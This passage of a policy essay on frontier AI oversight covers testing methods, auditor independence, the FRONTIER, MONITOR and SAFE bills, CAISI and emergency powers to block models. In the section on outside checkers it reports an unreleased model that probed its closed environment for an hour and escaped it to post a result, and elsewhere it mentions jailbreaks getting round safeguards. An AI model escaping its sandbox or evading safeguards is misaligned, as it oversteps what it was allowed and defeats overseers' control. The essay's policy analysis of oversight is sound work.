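1. build a copy of such a company's network and define success, such as taking control of a particular machine
2. give the model suitable tools and keep improving its instructions, because a clumsy setup would make a capable model look weak
3. run the task many times and compare the results with those of human experts and older models
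4. switch the safeguards on and try to get around them
5. judge what the results would mean outside the laboratory

A tester with a few days and a small computing budget can easily miss an ability that a patient criminal would find, because the tester can make fewer attempts. If a model fails 20 times out of 20, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who tried 30 times would have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

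Developers may also train a model on the tests, deliberately or by accident. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes updating the tests about every quarter and eventually having outsiders write some that developers never see.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique of OpenAI's plan for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Whoever writes the tests for these risks will largely decide what counts as dangerous.

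### What an outsider needs to see

A tester needs access to a version of the model with the safeguards switched off, as well as the version that customers use. If the customer version refuses to write an attack program, the tester can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or the safeguards blocked it. The difference matters because people can get around safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable's within days of its release.

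Internal logs show what a model did when nobody was testing it for bad behavior. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes an unreleased OpenAI model that received conflicting instructions about where to post a result. One instruction named GitHub, a public site for sharing code, which the model couldn't reach from its closed environment. The model spent an hour finding weaknesses in that environment, then used them to get out and post the result. OpenAI concluded that monitors must follow a whole task, because a harmful plan can consist of steps that each look harmless. An outside checker who sees only extracts from the logs would miss such a plan.

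The checker also needs to talk to staff, because engineers know which tests the company dropped and which version of a model their colleagues are using.

Each person who handles an unprotected model gives thieves another target, so a developer can reasonably insist that checkers work in its offices. Illinois lets developers ban checkers from taking notes, which is harder to justify because a checker without notes will struggle to defend a finding that the developer disputes.

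### Four possible checkers

| | Access | Skill | Independence | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Complete | Highest | Very little, since managers can overrule it | Immediate | Developer pays |
| Auditor the developer hires | Whatever the contract or law provides | Good on procedures, uneven on models | Weak if the developer can replace it | Usually once a year | Developer pays |
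| Licensed verification organization | Set by law | Depends on how strict licensing is | Better, but it still needs clients | At least every six months under the main federal bill | Developer pays the verifier, government pays for supervision |
| Government evaluators | Voluntary in the US and UK today | High, but few people | Independent of the company but not of politicians | Up to 30 days before release, or continuous if they work inside the company | Taxpayers, unless developers pay fees |

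No option in the table is best on every criterion. A developer's employees know the most about its model, but the main reason not to rely on them alone is that they work for the developer.

### When the company's own staff do the checking

The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX is a well-known case of a regulator relying too heavily on a manufacturer's employees. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. From 2009, Boeing itself selected and managed the employees who did this work, under the FAA's supervision.

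The Boeing 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made the software much more powerful late in development, and key FAA engineers didn't know about the change. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

The House Transportation Committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and had called the result "catastrophic." Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they perceived undue pressure. Congress later required the FAA to approve the people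 who do this work and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them.

As the MCAS case shows, people inside a company can know of a danger without the regulator finding out, even when some employees have a duty to the regulator. The internal safety teams that the White House accord requires don't have even that duty, since they report to their companies' boards. The late change to MCAS also resembles an AI developer retraining a model or connecting it to new tools after testing it.

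The comparison fails in other ways. The FAA had detailed engineering standards and decades of accident reports, and an aircraft's design changes slowly once it is in service. Delegation also has a better record than the 737 MAX crashes would suggest, because flying became extremely safe while the FAA relied on it. The FAA delegates because it has an enormous number of parts and designs to approve, whereas a government overseeing only a handful of frontier developers has less need to.

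### When the company pays the auditor

An outside auditor avoids the pressure of being the company's employee but still has to think about keeping it as a client. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. That was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, yet the firm approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Congress then barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect audit firms, but companies still pay their own auditors.

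Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate mortgage securities and could take their business to a more generous rival. In 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. It later downgraded 83% of them. The agencies also used bad models of the housing market, so this conflict doesn't explain the whole failure.

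The best evidence that payment itself matters comes from a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Normally, each factory chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution, and auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true level was higher. For randomly chosen factories, the researchers assigned the auditor, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund and sent people to repeat some measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories polluted less.

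AI laws include only part of this. Illinois bans fees that depend on an audit's result, but a developer there can still replace an auditor who reports too many problems. Both the Illinois law and the White House accord, which gives the companies until 31 December to hire auditors, let developers choose their own auditors.

Frontier AI auditors will also depend much more on each client than Andersen did on Enron. If four firms divided five developers among them, three would have only one client each and might close if they lost it. Repeating the measurements, which kept the Gujarat auditors honest, would work for a hacking test. It would work less well for judging whether a company's plan to prevent loss of control is good enough, because two competent checkers could honestly disagree.

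### How the FRONTIER Act would license verifiers

A House bill would give the government some control over who checks developers' safety claims. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Trahan has since revised it, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe the new version as one of three serious frontier AI bills before Congress in December.

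The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) would require every large developer to hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The largest developers would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether their frameworks and precautions were adequate. This second requirement would apply to developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI, and it would cover models they used only in-house.

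To get a license, an IVO would send the Commerce Department a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how its methods would keep up with new models. Officials would have to find that the plan was adequate and that the organization was independent of the AI industry. The developer would then have to give the IVO timely access to unredacted records, systems and staff. If the developer limited that access in any important way, the IVO would have to say so in its report.

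The IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. A senior IVO official would sign a statement that the report omitted nothing important. If the IVO decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

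The department would have to revoke the license of an IVO that lost its independence, ignored its own plan or used obsolete methods. It would also have to do so if a model the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This exception would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems. It could also lead them to list every conceivable fault to protect themselves, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

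The bill sets a strange standard for "adequate" precautions, accepting them if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to produce $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model could pass. Many people would reject that gamble, and a technical testing company has no special competence to accept it for them. It would make more sense for officials to set the tolerable level of risk and for verifiers to report whether a model exceeds it.

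The system would also take years to start. If the July text became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 August 2027. Even if the department licensed the first IVO that day, developers would have until August 2028 to retain one, and the first report might not arrive until early 2029. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* adds that the bill provides for the office responsible for this system only in a single line of its definitions.

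### Would a market of verifiers work?

Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, argues that AI changes too fast for Congress to write testing methods into law. Fathom would have the government set one public standard and let verifiers compete to find better ways to check whether developers meet it. Verifiers whose work failed in practice would lose their licenses. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* similarly argues that specialists in industry have more expertise and capacity than the Commerce Department.

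A single government tester with a poor method might keep using it for years, whereas several licensed verifiers would try different methods, and one might notice what the others had missed. But verifiers compete for developers' business, and developers may prefer an easy examiner to a good one. The threat of losing a license is useful against sloppy work that officials can detect, but much less useful against rare disasters, because a careless verifier could go unnoticed for years until the first catastrophe.

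Khan questions whether the United States needs a market for private safety assessors. OpenAI's blueprint assumes a supply of qualified private assessors that doesn't yet exist. The government uses private firms to check the security of cloud services because there are too many products for it to assess itself. Khan argues that there are only about five frontier developers, so government staff could assess them. They could start sooner than private firms, stay closer to classified information and avoid taking money from the companies they assess.

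That argument is persuasive for tests of the most dangerous abilities but weaker for routine checking. Khan partly concedes this by calling a mixture of public and private assessors reasonable if model versions and internal uses multiply. Reading thousands of pages of logs and checking whether a company followed its own rules requires a lot of labor but little access to state secrets. Private firms could do that work, especially if the government assigned them to developers and paid them from a common fund, as in Gujarat.

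Fathom and Khan both support giving government a larger role than companies' promises do. Fathom wants the bill to let officials press a company to fix a weakness before a catastrophe is imminent.

### A FINRA for AI

Hassabis proposes a single body funded by the industry. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Brokers must join and fund it.

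The AI version would use scores on a set of benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. Developers would at first share those models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of 2026 (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

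The idea was popular in July. Kahn lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella among its supporters, and even David Sacks thought it better than direct government regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had reportedly helped develop a similar plan. The White House accord in September created no such body.

The best argument for having a private board check developers' safety claims is that it could pay enough to hire good AI engineers. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts their pay at roughly $1 million a year, which is more than Congress lets civil servants earn. He also argues that a president would find a private board harder to control, now that presidents can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will.

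FINRA's record gives reason for caution. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. According to the consulting firm SLCG, FINRA labeled no brokerages "restricted" in the first year after it gained the power to apply that label to high-risk firms, although at least 13 deserved it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, objected to starting with a voluntary system and asked for a clear path to mandatory testing.

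Thomas thinks good design can reduce these problems. He proposes that independent members outnumber industry members on the board by two or three, as they do at FINRA, where the split is 12 to 10. Companies that supply computing power would fund the body, so that no developer could threaten its budget. A government supervisor could order the body to write a rule, and could impose its own if the body's response was inadequate.

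Those safeguards would help, but FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, none of which can easily dominate it. Its board has ten industry seats, which is more than the number of leading American AI developers. A similar body for AI would have so few members that every rule would have an obvious winner and loser among them, and outsiders would struggle to tell technical objections from commercial ones. Government evaluators would avoid that problem, though the federal government's treatment of its own testers does not support relying on them.

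### CAISSI

CAISI tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, assesses foreign models, and is supposed to coordinate other agencies' work on AI risks. No statute assigns it these duties, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, so a new administration could abolish it or give it different work.

The center has roughly 30 staff, as Gold reported, and about $15 million for 2026. Two-thirds of that money comes from Congress and the rest from a loan that the center is spending over two years. Axios cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the center needs $84 million a year to do the work assigned to it in President Trump's AI plan. OpenAI earns more than that in a day. The center's entire budget would pay for 15 AI engineers at $1 million each, with nothing left for their equipment. A House bill would write the center's duties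 into law but raise its funding only to $20 million.

Besides its money problems, the center has had trouble keeping a director. In April, the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, and the center still had no permanent director in November. A rule against former employees of AI companies would exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model. Khan suggests cooling-off periods and bans on handling a former employer's models, which would address conflicts of interest without losing the expertise.

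In June, administration officials told the center to stop publishing its reviews of models while they carried out the president's new order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. The story, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two unnamed former officials.

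Critics told the AP that politicians could soften or suppress findings to help the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Their view is plausible, since officials largely ignored the center's evaluations when they shut down Fable in June. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result, but outsiders couldn't tell while the center publishes nothing.

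### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's institute, founded in 2023, has about three times as many staff as CAISSI, the American center. By the AP's figures, its annual budget is around eight times what Congress gives CAISSI. It still can't demand access, but after the early delays it helped test Fable before launch.

The British institute also has better connections inside government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Transformer found that OpenAI and Anthropic, in their published documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, credited the institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American center with none. This doesn't prove the British testers are better. The American center found two serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, and it may have passed on later findings privately.

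The institute shows that a government can build a respected testing team in three years without a licensing law. But its influence depends on companies wanting its help, and a developer that expected a bad result could give the institute only a limited version of a model to test.

### Evaluators inside the company

Some tests require government involvement, whatever role private firms play. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that only the government could properly measure whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. The same applies to comparing a model's advice on biological weapons with secret intelligence.

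A review before release is also too late to catch problems during training or internal use. Stationing evaluators inside the company would help. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this at nuclear plants, and it normally moves its inspectors after at most seven years so that they don't become too close to the staff. Inspectors at an AI developer could read logs as engineers produced them, learn about new internal models and notice when a supposedly minor update gave a model new abilities.

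The evaluators would need a legal right to see those logs and a way to publish their main findings that neither the company nor the White House could block. CAISSI would also need more staff, because placing two evaluators at each of five developers would take up a third of its present staff.

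## Should a government be able to block a model?

The Commerce Department used export law to force Anthropic's newest models offline in June 2026 because no AI statute gave it the power to do so. Members of both parties have since written bills that would let officials stop a dangerous model openly and under stated conditions. The bills differ most in who has to prove what before officials can stop a model, which matters most when the model's testers disagree.

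### Three ways to stop a product

Dario Amodei wants frontier models to undergo testing similar to what the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires for aircraft, and in June he said the government should block dangerous models. The FAA has three separate powers over an unsafe aircraft. Proposals for AI often treat these as one power, although the three differ in who bears the burden of proof.

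An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of airliner until the FAA has certified the design. The manufacturer has to show that the design meets the agency's standards, so any doubt counts against the manufacturer. If AI models needed approval in the same way, a month's delay would mean that the developer lost a month of sales and its customers lost a month of use. Officials would hardly feel that loss. People would blame them for approving a model that helped someone attack a hospital, but few would notice that a useful model had arrived two months late.

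Under an emergency order, by contrast, a product stays in use until officials have a reason to stop it, and the potential victims bear the risk of any delay. On 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA grounded the aircraft, which it had certified two years earlier. American passengers were still flying on the MAX after China and the European Union had grounded it.

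The FAA can also order airlines to correct a particular defect by a deadline, and the aircraft often keeps flying in the meantime. The agency has to identify the defect and usually a repair that works. When a repair exists, this is the least disruptive option. In June, for example, an official with this power could have ordered Anthropic to block Amazon's jailbreak by a certain date and left Fable online, accepting some risk until then. Such an order is useless if nobody knows how to fix the defect, which may be true of a model that keeps trying to get out of its test environment.

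Blocking a model can be justified even when an attack is unlikely. Suppose that keeping a model offline for a month would cost its developer and users $1 billion, and that the model might enable an attack costing $20 billion during that month. On average, blocking the model saves more than it costs whenever the chance of an attack is above 5%. A judge who required proof that an attack was more likely than not would leave the model online even at a 40% chance, when the expected damage is $8 billion. But an official who acts at 5% will find, 19 times out of 20, that no attack was coming. Any useful blocking power will therefore produce many false alarms, and much of its design involves keeping them short and inexpensive.

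### The proposals

Three congressional bills and a draft that Anthropic sent to a few congressional offices cover most of the options. All four put the Commerce Department in charge. The table draws on the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the comparison that Hashim and colleagues published on 4 December, and Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026).

| | FRONTIER Act (July) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | Anthropic's draft (October) |
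|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the model? | Licensed verification organizations | Verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the company | Evaluators that certify themselves |
| What stops it? | An emergency order from the Commerce Secretary | Lack of approval | Failure to meet federal standards, or the Secretary's decision that it is too dangerous | A court order that Commerce requests |
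| Stages covered | Development, internal use and release | Release | Internal use and release | Release |
| Who has to make the case? | The Secretary, mostly after the order takes effect | The developer, before release | The developer, against the standards; the Secretary in an emergency | Commerce, before any order |

The FRONTIER Act would create licensed verifiers, but its power to block a model doesn't depend on them. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk." Catastrophic means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

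- given help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that isn't publicly available
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk," and a catastrophic risk as one that is "foreseeable and material." Under this wording, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster doesn't have to be close. A Secretary could argue that a model with a material chance of helping to build a cyberweapon meets the test as soon as its training ends. A court might read "imminent" more strictly, and the bill sets no probability threshold that would settle the question.

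A company that defied an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day. A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in about $110 million a day, so it could afford to pay. Prison is a better deterrent, and anyone who willfully broke an order, or directed someone else to, could be sentenced to up to ten years.

For less extreme dangers, the July bill is much weaker. A verifier can recommend corrections, and the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about them. The verifier then has a week to say whether that is adequate, and the government gets the developer's account within 30 days of the original report. The bill penalizes a developer for not answering, but it has no express penalty for declining to make the corrections. It tells Commerce to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action," which might fill the gap, but the phrase appears among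 the rules for licensing verifiers and may apply only to them.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, argues that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. For example, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in within 72 hours, because the July bill counts loss of control as an incident even when nobody gets hurt. But the Secretary would have needed evidence of a material risk of something far worse to issue an order.

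Representative Lori Trahan published a revised version in November. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, it adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement and sets minimum federal requirements that states may exceed. It would still let the government block dangerous models, but its reviewers at Transformer consider it the least prescriptive of the three congressional bills because it has no binding federal safety standards.

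Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of these bills that would set up full licensing, with approval required before release. Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that the law should require "truly independent monitors" inside every AI company. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. That's true of the effect on a cautious developer, but releasing a model without approval would be illegal under MONITOR, whereas at present it is only risky.

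The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, relies on government staff instead of private verifiers. These staff would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. The draft would also let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. The Secretary would get the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the rest, including the testing regime, would take effect 18 months after the draft became law.

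Anthropic's draft protects developers far more than the FRONTIER Act does. The trigger is about the same, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), but Commerce couldn't issue the order itself. It would have to take a detailed case to a federal court, where the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

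Hashim quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who complained that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of not blocking the model. That is a little unfair, since Commerce would have to prove the model is dangerous to win. Still, if the statute lists only the harm of blocking the model, a judge will probably give that harm extra weight.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, compared the procedure to the way officials deal with urgent dangers in workplaces and chemical plants. He wanted to guard against abuse but accepted that "the bar can’t be so high that the power never gets used." In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes this statement and answers that workplace safety law lets officials get a temporary court order without first notifying the company, so in practice they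 stop the danger and argue later. He wants the same sequence for frontier models because some mistakes with them can't be undone. Anthropic has since promised changes to the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The draft is also much weaker than the aviation rules Amodei uses as an analogy. An aircraft manufacturer has to convince the FAA before anyone flies, whereas under the draft a developer could release a model and wait for the government to convince a judge. Under OpenAI's federal blueprint, a stronger CAISI and private assessors it certifies would examine models. That could produce better evidence, but it wouldn't stop a release unless someone also had the power to act on a bad result.

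Several narrower bills deal only with emergencies. One House "kill switch" bill would give the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence and the Commerce Secretary. Its possible triggers include 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu, compared with 50 deaths or $1 billion in the FRONTIER Act. An emergency power should be usable before people die, and this one might be, because the bill also lists attempts by a model to hide its abilities or evade a shutdown order.

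### A model that divides the experts

A hypothetical developer with $40 billion in revenue plans to release a new model in two weeks. The model passes its tests on biological weapons and loss of control, but the evaluators disagree about cyberattacks. One team asked 20 amateurs to break into a copy of an electricity company's network with the model's help. Six succeeded, compared with 1 out of 20 who had only a search engine, and the team calls this serious help. Another team found that 5 out of 20 amateurs succeeded with an older model that anyone can use, and concludes that the new one adds almost nothing. Both sets of results could be correct, because the teams disagree about what to compare the model with.

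Under the July FRONTIER Act, the developer could release the model without asking for permission. A verifier who concluded that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but one who was still undecided would not have to report. Even without such a report, the Secretary could act on a "preliminary determination" alone, including before the release date, but would normally have to warn the developer first and let it respond or fix the problem.

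The developer would then cite the older model in its defense. The July text excludes information that people can already get in similar form, but only if they can get it from "a source other than a foundation model," so an older chatbot doesn't count. The developer could make a better argument from a different clause, which covers only assistance that "is not publicly available," by saying that an old public model makes the assistance publicly available. Anthropic made much the same point about Amazon's jailbreak in June, so this ambiguity would come up in the first real case.

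From there the timetable would run as follows, if the developer used all the time it had:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide after the hearing |
| 45 | The order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final one |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding |

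At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, and the first team's results would probably be enough. A court could review the final order, but could overturn it only on grounds such as unreasonableness or legal error. Judges usually let an agency choose between competing experts if it explains its choice. The government would therefore probably win. If the model would have brought in a quarter of its developer's revenue, the first 45 days alone would cost the developer about $1.2 billion.

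The July text allows the Secretary to limit an order to particular users or uses, or to apply it only while a given safeguard is missing, rather than block the model entirely. With the evidence this divided, the sensible order would let the developer release the model to the public with its hacking abilities filtered out and give the full version to vetted security firms.

Under MONITOR, nobody would have to show that an attack was likely. The developer would have to win approval, perhaps by adding filters and asking both teams to repeat their tests. A tie would keep the model off the market until it was resolved, so the deadline for a decision would matter as much as the standard.

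Under the SAFE draft, government evaluators would have found the disagreement before the developer's own staff started to rely on the model. If Commerce had written its standards well, they would already specify whether to compare a new model with a search engine or with other models. That would be an advantage, because otherwise someone has to settle the question under pressure, with billions of dollars at stake. For the first 18 months, though, the Secretary would have only the emergency power and would face the same choice as under the FRONTIER Act.

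Under Anthropic's draft, the developer would release the model, and Commerce would have to make its own case in court. Mowshowitz points out that the government's only source of information from inside the company would probably be an evaluator picked by the developer. The judge would hear both sides and decide afresh. If the evidence seemed evenly balanced, the government would lose because it has the burden of proof, even though a 50% chance of serious help with cyberattacks would greatly worry most people.

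### False alarms and political misuse

The June shutdown may have been a false alarm, since weaker models could apparently do what the jailbreak made Fable do. And blocking a model that is good at hacking takes it away from defenders as well as attackers. These are good arguments for narrow orders, and Lutnick moved to one after two weeks, when he partly restored access to Mythos. They are weaker arguments against a government having the power to block models at all, since officials can lift a mistaken order within days but can't reverse a successful attack on a power grid.

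The objection that a government could misuse this power for political ends is harder to answer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says the Trump administration has "repeatedly singled out one AI company" for arbitrary rules and sanctions, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use. The FRONTIER Act would give the emergency power to the same office that sent the June letter. The Secretary would appoint the new under secretary responsible for AI security and would have to consult that official, but wouldn't need their agreement.

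The July text has one strong protection, which is that its own procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that received another letter like Lutnick's could ask a court to declare it unenforceable. But the protection depends on the reason officials give. If they cited foreign espionage instead of catastrophic risk, the developer would have to persuade a judge that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real motive. The clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, so it might apply to an informal request, but a company that complies with such a request is unlikely to sue over it.

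Anthropic's draft tries to prevent misuse by requiring a judge's approval before the government can block a model. Hashim sees the draft as an attempt at self-protection by a company that "a capricious executive branch" has targeted. But it would give Anthropic limited protection. Cimino said the court procedure wouldn't replace export controls or the government's other national security powers, so an official who wanted to punish Anthropic could avoid the judge by using the same kind of letter as in June.

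### Startups and open models

Licensing favors companies that can afford to wait. A startup that spends $20 million a month and waits three months for approval spends $60 million before it earns anything from the model, while a large rival has income from existing products. Emergency orders don't have this effect, because they cost a developer nothing until it receives one. The FRONTIER Act's audits cost money, however, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry complaints about the "aggressive auditing regime" in a June version of the bill. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, responded to such concerns by saying that the bill covers "only the handful of companies" with the most powerful models and leaves out startups, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte.

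That is accurate for the expensive duties but not for the emergency power, which applies to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue. This seems right, since a small company's model can be just as dangerous. However, the bill goes too far in protecting small developers by letting Commerce raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. As training methods improve, developers will need less compute for the same abilities, and a dangerous model could fall outside the emergency power.

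Open-weight models are the hardest case for emergency orders, because officials cannot recall weights that people, including hackers, have already copied. The July FRONTIER Act would extend an order to modified versions of a blocked model, including fine-tuned and merged ones, and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. The order would also bind people who know about it and act together with the developer, but that would not include a stranger abroad who had simply downloaded the weights. An order could still stop the developer from hosting the model or publishing the next version.

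A government can usefully intervene on an open model only before its weights are published. That is a strong argument for requiring approval to release the weights of the most capable models, even if emergency orders are enough for models that stay on a company's servers. The White House's August framework exempts open models from its review, although the safety case for reviewing them is stronger than for closed models.

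Developers of open models have serious objections to an approval rule. Approval would be especially hard for them to get because they would have to show that a model is safe even after strangers remove its safeguards, which nobody can yet do for a very capable model. The rule could therefore amount to a ban on open frontier models, which would hurt researchers who need to see inside a model and customers who don't want to depend on a few large companies. A ban also wouldn't bind Chinese developers, whose open models Americans could still download. A rule against publishing weights could also conflict with the First Amendment. At least one federal appeals court has treated source code as protected speech, but the status of model weights is unsettled.

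A waiting period would be a reasonable compromise. The developer would first offer the model only through its own servers, for perhaps 60 days, and could then publish the weights unless officials had ordered it not to. Outsiders would have time to find problems like Amazon's jailbreak while the developer could still switch the model off. The rule should apply only to models that score above a high threshold on tests of dangerous abilities, since two months is a long time for a small developer. It wouldn't help with Chinese models, and if those are already as good at hacking as the American model, there is little point in delaying its release.

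### Safeguards for the developer

Six days after the June letter, four House members, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department for its legal authority, its technical evaluations and its criteria for restoring access, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). Two of the four, Jay Obernolte and Franklin, went on to sponsor the FRONTIER Act, and the emergency section of the July text answers the letter almost point by point. Under it, the Secretary would have to:

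- describe the danger with "reasonable particularity" and state what would end the order
- give the developer all the information behind the order before a hearing
- send Congress a copy within three days and publish final orders, with redactions
- answer a request to lift the order within 14 days
- lift it once the risk has passed or the developer has met the stated criteria

He also couldn't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. Anthropic had none of this in June.

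The July text still has two flaws. First, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. An order with no good evidence behind it could therefore keep a model offline for up to 45 days, and if the Secretary then let it lapse, the company might never get a ruling. Second, the Secretary has to prepare a technical assessment before a final order only if he has published methods for making one. This gives him a reason not to publish any, because without them he has less work to do and the developer has less to challenge.

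A better rule would combine the speed of the FRONTIER Act with the court review in Anthropic's draft. The order would take effect at once, and the government would have to ask a court to confirm it within, say, 14 days, the normal length of a federal court's temporary order issued without notice to the other side. The judge could review classified evidence in private. At that first stage, the government should have to show only a serious risk, because a short block does much less harm than a disaster. To keep the model offline for months, it should have to prove more, because the harm from the block grows every month and officials have had time to run proper tests. Mowshowitz also wants a formal procedure that companies could quickly challenge in court.

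Someone other than the Secretary should make the technical finding. The director of the Commerce Department's testing center could do it, if Congress first gave the center a legal basis and protected the director from being fired for an unwelcome result. The Secretary would still decide whether to act, but would have to explain publicly any decision to block a model the government's testers thought safe or to leave alone one they thought dangerous.

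In August, a group of senators asked for a "public, durable, and technically grounded" framework in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026). They argued that clear rules would help national security by giving customers a reason to keep building on American models. A foreign bank that lost access to Fable overnight in June, for example, would probably be more willing to keep building on American models if the rules were clear.

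### After the November elections

Democrats take control of Congress in January. Any bill the current Congress hasn't passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 expires and has to start again. In *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported that before the elections some Democrats feared Republicans would push through their own bill in these last weeks, but there is now very little time to do so.

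President Trump opposes federal legislation on frontier AI, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Even without a veto, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will have to find Republican support.

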